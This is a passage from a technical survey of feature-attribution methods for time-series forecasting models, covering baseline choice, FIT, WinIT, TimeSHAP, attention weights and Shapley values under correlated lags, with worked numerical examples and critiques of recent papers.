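With the model unchanged, changing the baseline alone moves the map's peak from one end of the window to the other. With a baseline of 0, the attributions explain why the forecast is 5.5 above zero, and the high recent values account for most of that. With a baseline of 10, the latest value, they explain why the forecast is 4.5 below it, and the low old values account for the difference. With the window mean as the baseline, the map peaks at both ends. None of these maps is wrong. As Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*,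 substituting a baseline explains a forecast only relative to that baseline.

Averaging over many windows removes the tilt only if the values at every lag are, on average, equally far from the baseline. A series that keeps growing violates this condition, and a fixed forecasting schedule can too. For example, suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to the last 24 hours of a load with a smooth daily cycle, and the baseline is the daily mean. If the utility always forecasts just after the hour of peak load, the last three hours get 19% of the profile, compared with an even share of 12.5%. If it always forecasts six hours later, they get 5%. Averaging over a year of windows doesn't change these figures, because every window ends at the same hour.

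The tilt is strongest when the baseline lies within or near the range of the data. In the first example, a baseline of −100 is between 101 and 110 units from all ten values, and the share of the last three lags falls to 31%, almost the same as for saliency. A remote baseline is therefore fairly harmless for a linear forecaster. It may be a poor choice for a nonlinear network, because the method then evaluates the network on inputs unlike anything in its training data.

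Hertel and colleagues avoid the need for a baseline by building a forecaster that accepts missing inputs. Their transformer, SHAPformer, trains with some inputs hidden by blocking attention to them, so no substitute value enters the calculation. On artificial hourly data whose correct attributions they could calculate, its average error in feature importance was 1.6 percentage points. The best of three sampling methods, applied to an ordinary transformer of nearly equal accuracy, had an error of 5.4 points. Part of that gap may come from differences between the two transformers. SHAPformer also groups past load into seven daily blocks to keep the number of combinations manageable, so its attributions can compare yesterday with last week but can't show a peak within the last day.

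### Scoring an observation at its own time step

Some methods have a scoring rule that favours certain times before the model plays any part. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, introduced one called Feature Importance in Time, or FIT. It explains classifiers that update a prediction at every step, such as a hospital model that revises a patient's risk of death each hour. Write $p_t$ for the prediction after step $t$, and $p_{t-1,S}$ for the prediction when the model has the whole past but only the variables in $S$ at step $t$, with a generative model filling in the others. The score is

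$$I(S,t) = D(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) - D(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1,S})$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The first term measures how far the prediction moved when the new observations arrived. The second measures how much of that movement remains unexplained when the model is given only $S$. The method therefore credits an observation only for changing the prediction at its own time step. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that delayed effects are outside the scope of their work, though they outline an extension.

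With a single series, $S$ contains everything, so the second term is zero and FIT attributes the entire change in the prediction to the newest observation, whatever caused it. For example, the seasonal-naive rule forecasts the next hour's load by copying the reading at lag 24. Suppose its forecasts have a fixed spread, so that the divergence is defined. If yesterday's load rose from 40 to 60 between two consecutive hours, today's forecast also jumps from 40 to 60. FIT attributes that jump to the newest reading, which the rule ignores. Applied to the final forecast alone, the same formula would put 100% on lag 1 for any model. FIT is designed to find the moments when a prediction changes, so its map doesn't show how a single forecast depends on readings at different lags.

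Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, tested attribution methods on delayed effects. In their artificial data, a spike in one of three variables switches the label from 0 to 1, either at once or two steps later. Each method had to find the spike responsible and was scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

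| Method | Immediate effect | Delay of two steps |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 |
| Occlusion with values drawn from the data | 0.944 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 |
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 |

WinIT, short for Windowed Feature Importance in Time, is their own method. To score the observation at step $a$ for the prediction at a later step $b$, it hides the variable from $a$ to $b$ and measures the change in the prediction, $i(a,b)$. It then hides the variable from $a+1$ to $b$ and takes the difference:

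$$I(a,b) = i(a,b) - i(a+1,b)$$

Later values often reveal what a hidden value was, so it is important to hide them too. When Leung and colleagues varied the method's window length, its performance on the delayed spikes rose until the window reached three steps, the two-step delay plus the current step. Observations older than the window get no credit for a prediction, so the analyst's choice of window sets the longest memory the map can show.

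WinIT's final score for an observation is its average effect on the predictions that follow, up to the length of the window. Near the end of the series fewer predictions follow, so averaging creates a recency tilt of its own. Suppose a model's prediction at each step depends only on the observation at that step, and every observation matters equally. With a window of ten, an early observation has one effect of 1 and nine of 0, so it scores 0.1. The last observation can affect only the prediction at its own step, so it scores 1. Over 48 steps, the last one gets 15% of the total, where an even share would be 2%. Leung and colleagues also tried the maximum instead of the average, which would remove this tilt but did slightly worse in their deletion tests.

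The tilt did not dominate in practice. On a recurrent network that predicts deaths in intensive care from 48 hourly readings, WinIT's highest-ranked observations were spread fairly evenly over time. Integrated gradients ranked later hours higher on the same network, while occlusion tended to rank earlier ones higher. Leung and colleagues think vanishing gradients probably explain the late emphasis of integrated gradients. The disagreement shows that the method affected the timing in at least some of these maps, but we can't tell which ones because we don't know how the network's true dependence is distributed over time.

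### Pruning old events

Shapley values take a lot of computation and become noisy for long sequences. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem by merging old events into a single block. The method was developed for a recurrent network that scores bank transactions for signs of a stolen account. To hide an event, it replaces the event's values with averages from the training data.

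The algorithm starts at the recent end. It splits the sequence into the latest event and everything older, and computes the exact Shapley value of the older part. With $v$ for the model's output when only the named part keeps its actual values, this is

$$\phi_{\text{old}} = \tfrac12\big[v(\text{old}) - v(\text{none})\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\text{all}) - v(\text{recent})\big]$$

If the absolute value of the older part's attribution is below a tolerance, the algorithm merges the events in that part into one block. Otherwise it moves the split one event further back and repeats the test. The block keeps its total attribution, so the attributions still add up, but the map no longer shows how that total divides among the events in the block.

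Pruning with a tolerance of 0.025 cut the median sequence from 138.5 events to 14 and the relative variation between repeated runs from 1.71 to 0.98. This added stability matters because, without pruning, 32,000 samples cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations in the median sequence, and the resulting noise could easily hide a pattern.

The test uses the sum, however, which can be small because large effects cancel. Suppose a load forecaster adds yesterday's change at the same hour to the latest reading, so $f(x) = x_1 + x_{24} - x_{25}$, and all three readings are 10 above the baseline. The attributions are 10, 10 and −10, so lag 1 has a third of the total magnitude. The attributions for the older lags sum to zero, so the algorithm stops at its first split and merges lags 2 to 168. The map then shows lag 1 and a block with zero attribution, although the forecaster weights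 two readings from the day before as heavily as lag 1. Checking the sum of absolute attributions would prevent this, but it would require the individual values that pruning is meant to avoid computing.

For the fraud model, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average. The common practice of applying ordinary Shapley software to a recurrent network's current input, while leaving its stored state alone, gives that input 100% by construction. Individual sequences also differed widely. In one with 286 events, the current transaction contributed 0.001 to a score of 0.84, while the events one and four steps earlier contributed 0.24 and 0.48. The event four steps earlier began a well-known pattern in which a thief changes the account settings, logs in and transfers money.

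Even the 41% partly reflects which predictions were explained. Bento and colleagues explained the first positive prediction in each sequence. The model had not flagged any earlier transaction, so something recent had usually pushed the score over the threshold. A random sample of predictions might have a flatter profile.

### Multiplying by a separate time score

*WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025) sharpens the attribution map in time by multiplying two scores. The first measures how much the output changes when one variable is masked at one lag. The second, the time score, measures the change when all the variables at that lag are masked together, and is normalised before the multiplication.

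For a single series the two scores are the same number, so if normalising only rescales the time score, the product squares the profile, which makes any peak look steeper. For exponential smoothing with a rate of 0.3, squaring raises the share of lag 1 from 30% to 51% and that of the last five lags from 83% to 97%, and lowers the mean lag from 3.3 to 2.0. If the largest weight were at lag 24, squaring would exaggerate that peak instead, so the method does not inherently favour recent values. However, squaring means the share on the last few steps cannot be compared with the same figure from another method.

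Islam and Fox evaluated WinTSR by masking the highest-ranked 5 to 15% of inputs and measuring the change in the output, and it had the best average rank on all three of their data sets. This test uses only the ranking of the inputs, so the good scores are no evidence that the height of a peak is right. Squaring does not change the ranking within a single series, so on one series WinTSR would score exactly the same as plain masking with the same replacement values. Its advantage in their experiments, where the electricity data had five variables and the hospital data 32, must come from how it ranks inputs across variables.

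In their example maps for the electricity and traffic forecasts, most methods peaked at the latest hour and again 24 hours earlier. For a patient in intensive care, four methods applied to the same transformer gave different results. WinIT and an older rescaling method placed the most important inputs in the last 12 hours, while WinTSR and plain masking also found important ones in the first 12.

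### NVExplain and a ranking fixed by its formula

In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) propose a method based on a forecaster's internal states instead of its inputs. The method passes a deletion test that seems demanding at high rates, but its formula almost entirely determines how it ranks the lags.

The method slides the input window along the series and records the network's internal state $Z_\tau$, a list of numbers, at each position $\tau$. The distance between successive states, $m_\tau = \lVert Z_{\tau+1} - Z_\tau \rVert$, is what Li and colleagues call semantic flow. For a forecast made at position $t$, the score of lag $j$ at horizon $h$ is

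$$S(j,h) = \sum_{a=0}^{j-1} m_{t-1-a}\, e^{-a/s_h}$$

where $a$ is the age of a movement, with 0 for the most recent, and $s_h$ grows with the horizon. An exponential function then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 over the lags.

Each distance is zero or positive, and so is each exponential weight. Raising $j$ by one adds another such term to the sum, so the score can never fall as $j$ rises. This holds for any network and any series. The weights in the kernel do decay with age, but the running sum accumulates them, so the decay only makes the later increases smaller. Four lags with $s_h = 2$ are enough to show the effect:

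| Movement of the internal state, newest first | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 11% | 21% | 30% | 38% |
| 5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 23% | 25% | 26% | 26% |

In the second row, the newest movement is fifty times larger than any other, yet lag 1 still gets the smallest share. The network affects how steep the profile is but not which way it slopes.

As printed, the formula favours the oldest lags, but the caption of the paper's map for weather data describes an attribution that "concentrates on recent lags". The software may count $j$ from the oldest lag, or it may compute something other than the printed formula. If only the direction of counting differs, lags are ranked from newest to oldest for every model, so a recent peak in such a map is a property of the formula.

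Li and colleagues tested the method on MOMENT, a time-series foundation model, with a 512-step window, the most recent 128 lags and 72 horizons. They replaced the top-ranked lags with the data set's mean. A horizon passed if this changed its forecast by more than a minimum amount and by clearly more than replacing random or bottom-ranked lags did. The table gives the percentage of horizons that passed.

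| Method | Weather | Exchange rates | ETTh1 (transformer) | Influenza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 7.4 | 17.3 | 13.9 | 17.0 |
| Attention weights | 54.2 | 13.3 | 21.8 | 15.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 48.5 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 76.1 |
| TimeSHAP | 64.8 | 67.6 | 99.1 | 44.4 |
| Semantic flow | 96.3 | 88.9 | 99.1 | 67.1 |
| Semantic flow with fitted linear models | 72.1 | 59.9 | 96.8 | 50.6 |

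Li and colleagues conclude that movements of the internal state identify the lags that matter better than methods working on the inputs. A fixed newest-first order would explain the results at least as well. Under that order, replacing the top-ranked lags changes one solid block of values just before the forecast origin, and most forecasters react strongly to that. The controls are much milder, because random lags have intact neighbours with similar values and the bottom-ranked lags would be the oldest of the 128. The comparison doesn't include a newest-first ranking made without MOMENT, which might score just as well, so the pass rates can't show that semantic flow adds anything.

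If the order really is newest first, the rates may still indicate that MOMENT's forecasts on weather and exchange rates depend more on the latest block of values than on scattered or older ones. On influenza, integrated gradients passed more often than semantic flow, so a map computed from the model's own gradients apparently captured influential lags that the fixed order missed.

Two other results in the paper fit this reading. On ETTh1, small changes to the input moved MOMENT's internal state about twenty times as much as on any other data set. This should make a method based on those states less reliable, yet ETTh1 has the highest pass rate. Li and colleagues suggest that strong dependence on time can survive unstable internal states, but a ranking that hardly depends on those states would also be unaffected. The variant in the last row of the table fits small linear models to MOMENT's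 actual forecasts, so its map depends more on the forecaster's behaviour, but it passed less often on all four data sets. Li and colleagues attribute this to the linear models' approximation error, which may well contribute.

Li and colleagues also treat the smoothness of their maps as a strength of the method. On weather data, a measure of roughness was 0.010 for semantic flow and 0.474 for TimeSHAP. A running sum with decaying weights is smooth whatever the model does, so this difference is not evidence of a better explanation.

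### Reading attention weights as explanations

Attention weights take no extra computation and are already indexed by time step, so developers of forecasting models often present them as explanations. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019) treats them as a guide to which past steps the model's forecasts depend on. In its plots, the weights spike at daily intervals for electricity and traffic, are largest over the last few days for retail sales, and are flat on average for the volatility of asset prices.

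An input's contribution depends on more than its attention weight, because an attention layer multiplies each weight by a value that the network computes from that position. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for lag 1 and 0.3 for lag 24, both readings are 10, and the network computes a value of 1 from the first reading and 10 from the second. The contributions are then 0.7 and 3, so lag 1 supplies about 19% of the output despite having 70% of the attention.

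*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores in recurrent networks that classify text, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the average correlation was 0.37 with gradients and 0.3 with leave-one-out scores. When a simpler network processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. The recurrent networks probably scored lower because their state at one position already contains information from other positions, so a weight on that position is not a weight on that word alone. The same problem affects forecasting models with recurrent layers or several layers of attention.

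In their second experiment, they kept the trained network but changed its attention weights. They often found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction, and in one review, randomly shuffling the weights typically moved the output by only 0.006. They concluded that the original weights can't explain the prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a related result by Serrano and Smith, who also changed attention weights and found that large ones often failed to mark the representations that mattered most.

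Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) gave the main reply in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They find the weak correlations convincing but dispute the experiment with changed weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned jointly with the rest of the model, so swapping in arbitrary weights one input at a time doesn't produce a rival model that would attend that way. They also argue that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

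"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes several tests that also suit forecasters. The simplest fixes the attention weights at equal values and retrains the model. On one news data set the score, where 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so learned attention contributed little there. On diabetes diagnoses from hospital notes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test trains the network several times from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary without any manipulation. A third puts the trained attention weights into a simple network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the imported weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights.

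The imported weights mark informative words, but this finding reflects the data as much as the network that produced the weights. If a load forecaster's attention peaked at the latest hours, those weights could help a simpler model just because recent load is informative, even if the original forecaster relied on a different path through the network. The test with frozen weights is more useful for checking whether a recent peak reflects the network's own dependence. If retraining with equal attention does not reduce accuracy, the forecaster did not need the peak.

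Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete networks to make the same predictions with different attention, which answers their own objection to the earlier experiment. They succeeded, though the weights differed less than in Jain and Wallace's version, and on three of four data sets the new weights were much less useful to the simple network. According to the review of the debate, this success suggests that attention is not always faithful.

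Direct tests on forecasters are rarer. Akamatsu and Yamanaka (2026), in *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak*, studied a model that forecasts Panama's electricity load for the next 24 hours. In this model, a summary of the past week's load attends to 24 positions, each holding weather and calendar data for one of those hours. The results give little support for reading the hour with the most attention as the one that determines the daily peak. Over 31 days, the forecast peak had a median timing error of zero hours, while the attention peak was off by five. Attention within an hour of the true peak was only 1.16 times what an even spread would give.

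The weights had a similar shape from day to day, and they became almost flat when Akamatsu and Yamanaka replaced the weather with its training average. So a stable pattern that responds to the inputs can still fail to explain a particular output. The model uses one set of weights for all 24 predictions, so there is no obvious reason for them to concentrate on the peak hour, which makes the failure less damning. The test also concerns future inputs, so it is a reason for caution about reading attention along a time axis, but not direct evidence on recency.

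Attention does better in *CVTA* (2026), a forecaster for irregular measurements such as hospital tests. Joshi and Hauskrecht report that erasing attention supports their reading of the weights. However, the weights compare variables, and for each variable the model keeps only the latest value, the time since that measurement and the most recent slope. The forecaster therefore relies on recent data whatever the weights are. It also adds its attention-based corrections directly to the variable's last value. Because that value bypasses attention, even faithful weights leave out what may be the forecast's largest dependence on a recent input.

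## Correlated neighbouring values and the division of credit between them

Electricity load usually changes little from one hour to the next, so the readings at lags 1 and 2 are nearly the same. In the first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.9, for instance, neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.9. A forecaster can get almost the same information from either reading, and an attribution method has to divide the credit between them. The division depends partly on convention, and some conventions remove a recent peak that others show.

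### One forecast, several divisions of credit

For example, a forecaster receives two readings and repeats the latest, so $f(x) = x_1$. Both readings are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Today both equal 1, so the forecast is 1, compared with a baseline forecast of 0.

With marginal replacement and the mean as the baseline, the closed form for linear forecasters gives Shapley values of 1 for lag 1 and 0 for lag 2. Conditional replacement instead fills a hidden reading with the value that the visible one implies. If only lag 2 is visible, the expected reading at lag 1 is 0.9, and so is the forecast. Revealing lag 2 first therefore earns it 0.9 and leaves 0.1 for lag 1, while revealing lag 1 first earns it the whole 1. The Shapley values average the two orders:

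$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.9) = 0.55, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.9) + \tfrac12(0) = 0.45$$

| Way of dividing the credit | Lag 1 | Lag 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Conditional, oldest reading revealed first | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Conditional, newest reading revealed first | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional leave-one-out | 0.1 | 0 |

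Conditional Shapley values remove most of the peak at lag 1, although the forecaster never uses lag 2. Averaging over many windows doesn't restore the peak, since lag 1 then gets 58% of the profile and lag 2 gets 42%. In a 24-hour window where every reading is 1, lag 1 gets 26% of the credit and the mean lag is 5.1 instead of 1, so the profile mostly reflects the autocorrelation of the series.

Conditional replacement can also add recency. If the forecaster repeats lag 2 instead of lag 1, their attributions swap, and lag 1 gets 0.45 even though the forecaster ignores it.

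Giving both orders equal weight is also a choice. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes using causal knowledge to weight the orders. Earlier load can influence later load but not the reverse, so an analyst might count only the order that reveals the oldest reading first. Lag 2 then gets 0.9, and lag 1 gets credit only for the 0.1 by which it exceeds the value expected from lag 2.

### True to the model or true to the data

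Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither kind of replacement is right in general. Marginal values are true to the model because they show which inputs its formula uses, while conditional values are true to the data because they show which inputs carry information about the output, whether or not the model uses them. The two agree when the inputs are independent.

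Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. They then computed attributions for body mass index, which the model had never received. Its marginal values were zero, but its conditional values were nonzero because it correlates with the other inputs. An auditor might use conditional values to find out whether a model relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers excluded. These values would mislead an engineer who wants to know which sensor a forecaster needs.

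Their experiment in favour of marginal values used a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they set the inputs to their means in order of attributed importance and tracked the predicted risk. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was inevitable because the model was linear in the log odds of default, and the marginal value of an input is exactly the change in log odds from setting it to its mean. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what marginal values measure than of applicants' need for them.

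The experiment that supports conditional values used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes and fitted a lasso, a linear model whose penalty sets many weights to zero. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. The lasso tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group, and conditional values assign some of that gene's credit to the others.

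They found that changing the penalty used in training was a faster remedy. With the elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated inputs, marginal values also recovered more of the true genes than with the lasso. The elastic net took seconds to fit, whereas estimating the matrices for the conditional values took six hours. For forecasters, this suggests that the choice of penalty can itself change a time profile. A lasso might put all the weight of the last three hours on lag 1, while an elastic net might divide it among all three with almost the same accuracy.

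A serious objection to marginal replacement, raised by defenders of conditional replacement, is that it evaluates the model on impossible inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* gives the example of a census record that combines "never married" with "husband". The equivalent in load data is a sudden jump. If neighbouring hourly readings have a correlation of 0.99 and both are one standard deviation above the mean, setting lag 1 to the mean creates a change seven times the standard deviation of ordinary hourly changes. As with a remote baseline, such inputs matter mainly for nonlinear networks.

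*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise called ManifoldShap, which evaluates the model only in regions where data are plausible. In a test with an input the model did not use, ManifoldShap's attribution to that input grew much less with correlation than the conditional value did. At a correlation of 0.99, however, the plausible region was so narrow that the two methods behaved similarly. The compromise may therefore help least with smooth series, whose neighbouring values are the most strongly correlated.

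Marginal Shapley values are suited to showing what a forecasting model depends on, though computing them can mean evaluating the model on impossible inputs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) adds that they are much simpler to estimate than conditional values. Conditional values are suited to showing where in the past the information lies.

Switching from mean replacement to conditional replacement moved the mean lag by about one step or less for eight of the nine forecasters that Zhao and colleagues examined. The exception was an LSTM for exchange rates, which had the most recent profile of the nine. Its mean lag rose from 9.7 to 12.7 in a 24-step window. The middle of that window is 12.5, so the switch removed all the recency that the mean lag had shown.

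### Two conditions and three small models

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) asks for more than a choice between the two. It sets two conditions that any attribution for a forecaster should meet:

- On-manifold evaluation: two models that agree on every input the data can produce must get identical attributions.
- Conditional separation: an input gets zero if, once the other inputs are known, it is independent of the forecast.

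The paper tests existing methods on forecasters with two inputs. In its first scenario, the latest reading is a multiple of the previous one plus noise, $x_1 = \delta x_2 + \varepsilon$. In the second, there is no noise, so $x_1 = \delta x_2$ exactly. The three models are

$$f_1 = \beta x_1, \qquad f_2 = \beta x_1 + \gamma x_2, \qquad f_3 = \beta x_1 + \gamma(x_1 - \delta x_2)$$

Model $f_1$ ignores lag 2 and $f_2$ uses it. Model $f_3$, from the second scenario, has a weight on lag 2, but the bracket is zero for all noise-free data, so $f_3$ always gives the same forecast as $f_1$. According to the paper, lag 2 should therefore score zero for $f_1$ and $f_3$ and above zero for $f_2$.

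The table gives the scores for lag 2. KernelSHAP is a standard estimator of Shapley values, ShapTime and TS-MULE hide stretches of the series, and Dynamask learns a mask over the inputs.

| Method | $f_1$ (should be 0) | $f_2$ (should be above 0) | $f_3$ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
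| Saliency | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

These results contradict one of the paper's main claims, its first theorem, which holds that both marginal and conditional Shapley values credit lag 2 in a model like $f_1$ because of the autocorrelation. The claim is true of conditional values, which gave 0.45 in the example above. For marginal values, however, KernelSHAP gives that lag 0.00, matching the closed form for linear forecasters. The confusion seems to come from the appendix, which uses "marginal" to mean conditioning on one input alone and averaging over the rest. That calculation does credit lag 2, but it does not produce marginal Shapley values.

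The paper considers WinIT, FIT and Dynamask the most promising, because they give no credit to lag 2 for $f_1$ or $f_3$. But WinIT and FIT also give lag 2 no credit for $f_2$, which does use it, so a method that always returned zero for lag 2 would do just as well. FIT may be such a method here, since it credits a reading only for changing the prediction at the same time step. Dynamask passes all three tests, but only because a score of 0.01 counts as detecting lag 2 in $f_2$. The same score counts as an error for TS-MULE on $f_1$.

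### Equal forecasts from different lags

If two models, such as $f_1$ and $f_3$, give the same forecast for every realistic input, no amount of data from the series can show which one a network has learned. The network's lag weights are then not identifiable from its forecasts, even though they are explicit in its formula.

A load series that follows a perfect daily sine wave makes the point more sharply. Both of these rules forecast the next hour without error:

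$$f_A(x) = x_{24}, \qquad f_B(x) = 1.93\,x_1 - x_2$$

The first rule, $f_A$, copies yesterday's reading. The second, $f_B$, continues the curve from its last two points. Its coefficient of 1.93 is $2\cos 15^\circ$, because the wave advances by 15 degrees an hour. Saliency, and the averaged profiles of marginal methods with the mean as baseline, assign none of the attribution to the last two lags for $f_A$ and all of it to them for $f_B$. Any weighted average of the two rules also forecasts perfectly, so the last two lags' share of the attribution could be anything from 0% to 100%.

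On-manifold evaluation would require the same map for both rules. This is reasonable if the question is only about forecasts for undisturbed data. But if a faulty meter adds 10 megawatts to the latest reading, $f_B$ rises by 19.3 megawatts and $f_A$ doesn't change. A utility that wants to know how a bad reading will affect its forecasts needs a method that gives the two rules different maps.

Real load is noisy, and noise usually makes one set of weights better than the others. Here it would favour $f_A$, because $f_B$ amplifies errors in its two readings. Training may still leave the weights poorly determined. Suppose a linear model with weights on two neighbouring lags is trained on 1,000 independent windows. If the lags have a correlation of 0.99 and the target has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of each weight is 0.22, while that of their sum is 0.03. Retraining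 on new data could easily move a fifth of the weight from lag 1 to lag 2 and barely change the accuracy. The sum of the two weights is a much more stable description of the model than either weight alone.

### What conditional separation costs

Conditional separation requires a method to give no credit to an input that adds nothing once the others are known. In the scenario without noise, lag 1 and lag 2 determine each other, so each is redundant once the other is known. The condition therefore gives both lags zero credit, even though the forecast varies with them. The paper scores only lag 2 and assumes that lag 1 should keep its credit, which its own condition doesn't allow.

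Its formal definition of a dependency has a similar flaw, because it also holds the forecasts for other horizons fixed. Under this definition, an autoregressive forecaster that predicts $0.9x_1$ for the next hour and $0.81x_1$ for the hour after would depend on none of its inputs, because either forecast determines the other.

The paper calls constructing a method that meets its two conditions the central open problem. In principle, leave-one-out with conditional replacement already meets both conditions. It evaluates the model only on realistic inputs, and it gives an input an average score of zero exactly when the other inputs determine the forecast. In practice, the conditional distribution is difficult to learn. The method can also leave much of the forecast unexplained, as in the last row of the first table, where it accounts for only 0.1 of a forecast of 1.

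Replacing a reading with a value predicted from its neighbours can also create a recent peak. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to every lag of an autoregressive series with coefficient 0.9. A reading inside the window has a neighbour on each side, and the two together predict it well. The latest reading has only one neighbour, so it is harder to predict, and replacing it changes the forecast by about 35% more on average. The same is true of the oldest reading, so the attributions rise at both ends of the window even though the model weights all lags equally.

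### How leave-one-out treats duplicates

Even with mean replacement, leave-one-out can miss duplicated information if it scores inputs by the change in the forecast's error instead of the change in the forecast. Zhao and colleagues, whose attributions divide the reduction in squared error among the inputs, tested this on artificial data. Two inputs were equally noisy copies of one signal that drove the target, and six others were pure noise. The pair's joint value is the rise in error when both are hidden. The table gives the share of this value that each method credited to the two inputs together, with the standard deviation over ten runs.

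| Correlation of the two inputs | Leave-one-out | Shapley values for single cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50% ± 3 | 104% ± 8 |
| 0.80 | 42% ± 8 | 109% ± 10 |
| 0.20 | 84% ± 32 | 72% ± 47 |

Zhao and colleagues explain that when one copy is missing, the other supplies the same information. A linear example gives the same figures for exact duplicates. The target is $s$, the forecast is $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, and both inputs equal $s$. Hiding one input halves the forecast and raises the squared error to $s^2/4$, while hiding both raises it to $s^2$. Leave-one-out therefore credits each copy with a quarter of the joint value, so together they receive half of it. Shapley values also count the case in which the other copy is hidden. Revealing a copy then removes three quarters of the error, so each copy's average credit is half the joint value.

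In this example, credit is lost only because the score is the squared error. If the score is the forecast, each copy gets half the credit, because leave-one-out and Shapley values are equal for linear forecasters. A time profile from ordinary occlusion therefore avoids this problem when the model is close to linear.

The pair can correctly receive 104% of its joint value because Shapley values must add up to the full reduction in error over all inputs, but no rule fixes the share of a particular pair. When Zhao and colleagues hid the whole history of an input at once instead of single cells, the pair received 347% of its joint value, and the split between the two copies was uneven and varied between runs. They attribute this to the different combinations of hidden inputs and to the unrealistic data created by erasing one copy's entire history.

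The copies here are separate variables, but neighbouring lags pose the same problem. If a model averages the similar readings of a whole night and also uses one isolated reading, error-based leave-one-out will favour the isolated reading. If that reading is the latest, the map will make the model look more dependent on recent values than it is.

### Scoring blocks of time

If near-duplicates cannot be separated reliably, an analyst can score them together. In the 24-hour example above, marginal replacement gives lag 1 all the credit and conditional replacement gives it 26%. If the lags are scored as two 12-hour blocks, the recent block gets 100% under marginal replacement and 86% under conditional replacement. The methods disagree less because readings in different blocks are mostly far apart and only weakly correlated. However, the map can't show a peak within a block, as with SHAPformer's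 daily blocks.

Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026), in *MotionBench-XAI*, compared such choices on classifiers of artificial movement data, for which they could calculate exact marginal and conditional Shapley values. How a method grouped the inputs (by time, by body joint or both) affected its accuracy more than how it replaced the hidden ones. Generative models that produced realistic replacements helped only when they had learned the conditional distribution well. They compared each method with the exact values for the kind of replacement it used, marginal or conditional, so their results measure how accurate the estimates were but don't show which kind of value an analyst should want.

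Blocks can differ in length. For load, they might be last night's trough and this morning's rise. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides a heartbeat into the named waves that cardiologists use and replaces each hidden wave with a plausible generated one. On artificial data, its explanations scored 0.87 for faithfulness when the test also regenerated the hidden regions, but −0.18 when the test used a neutral filler, so the advantage of realistic replacement depends on the test using it too.

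When blocks differ in length, each block's credit should also be compared with what it would receive if credit were spread evenly over the lags. *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series* (2026) sums absolute Shapley values over intervals of lags and reports an index in which 1 means average attribution per lag. Opposite effects within a block misled TimeSHAP's pruning test by cancelling, but they inflate a sum of absolute values. For example, if two readings are both 10 above the baseline, the rule $1.93x_1 - x_2$ gives a total of 29.3, although together the readings raise the forecast by only 9.3.

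### Filling gaps with the model's own forecasts

Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026), in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, keep single lags but choose the replacement to suit a series. Their auto-relevance function hides one lag at a time, fills it with a predicted value $\hat x_\ell$ and averages the squared change in the forecast over $N$ test windows:

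$$\mathrm{ARF}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(f\big(x^{(n)}\big) - f\big(x^{(n)}\text{ with } x_\ell \text{ set to } \hat x_\ell\big)\Big)^2$$

A second version uses the rise in squared error instead. The predicted value can come from a linear regression on all the other lags, but in the more complex cases Cardenas and colleagues got clearer results by using the forecaster's own one-step forecast. They also define a partial auto-relevance function. It averages over combinations of hidden lags, as Shapley values do, and expresses the result as shares.

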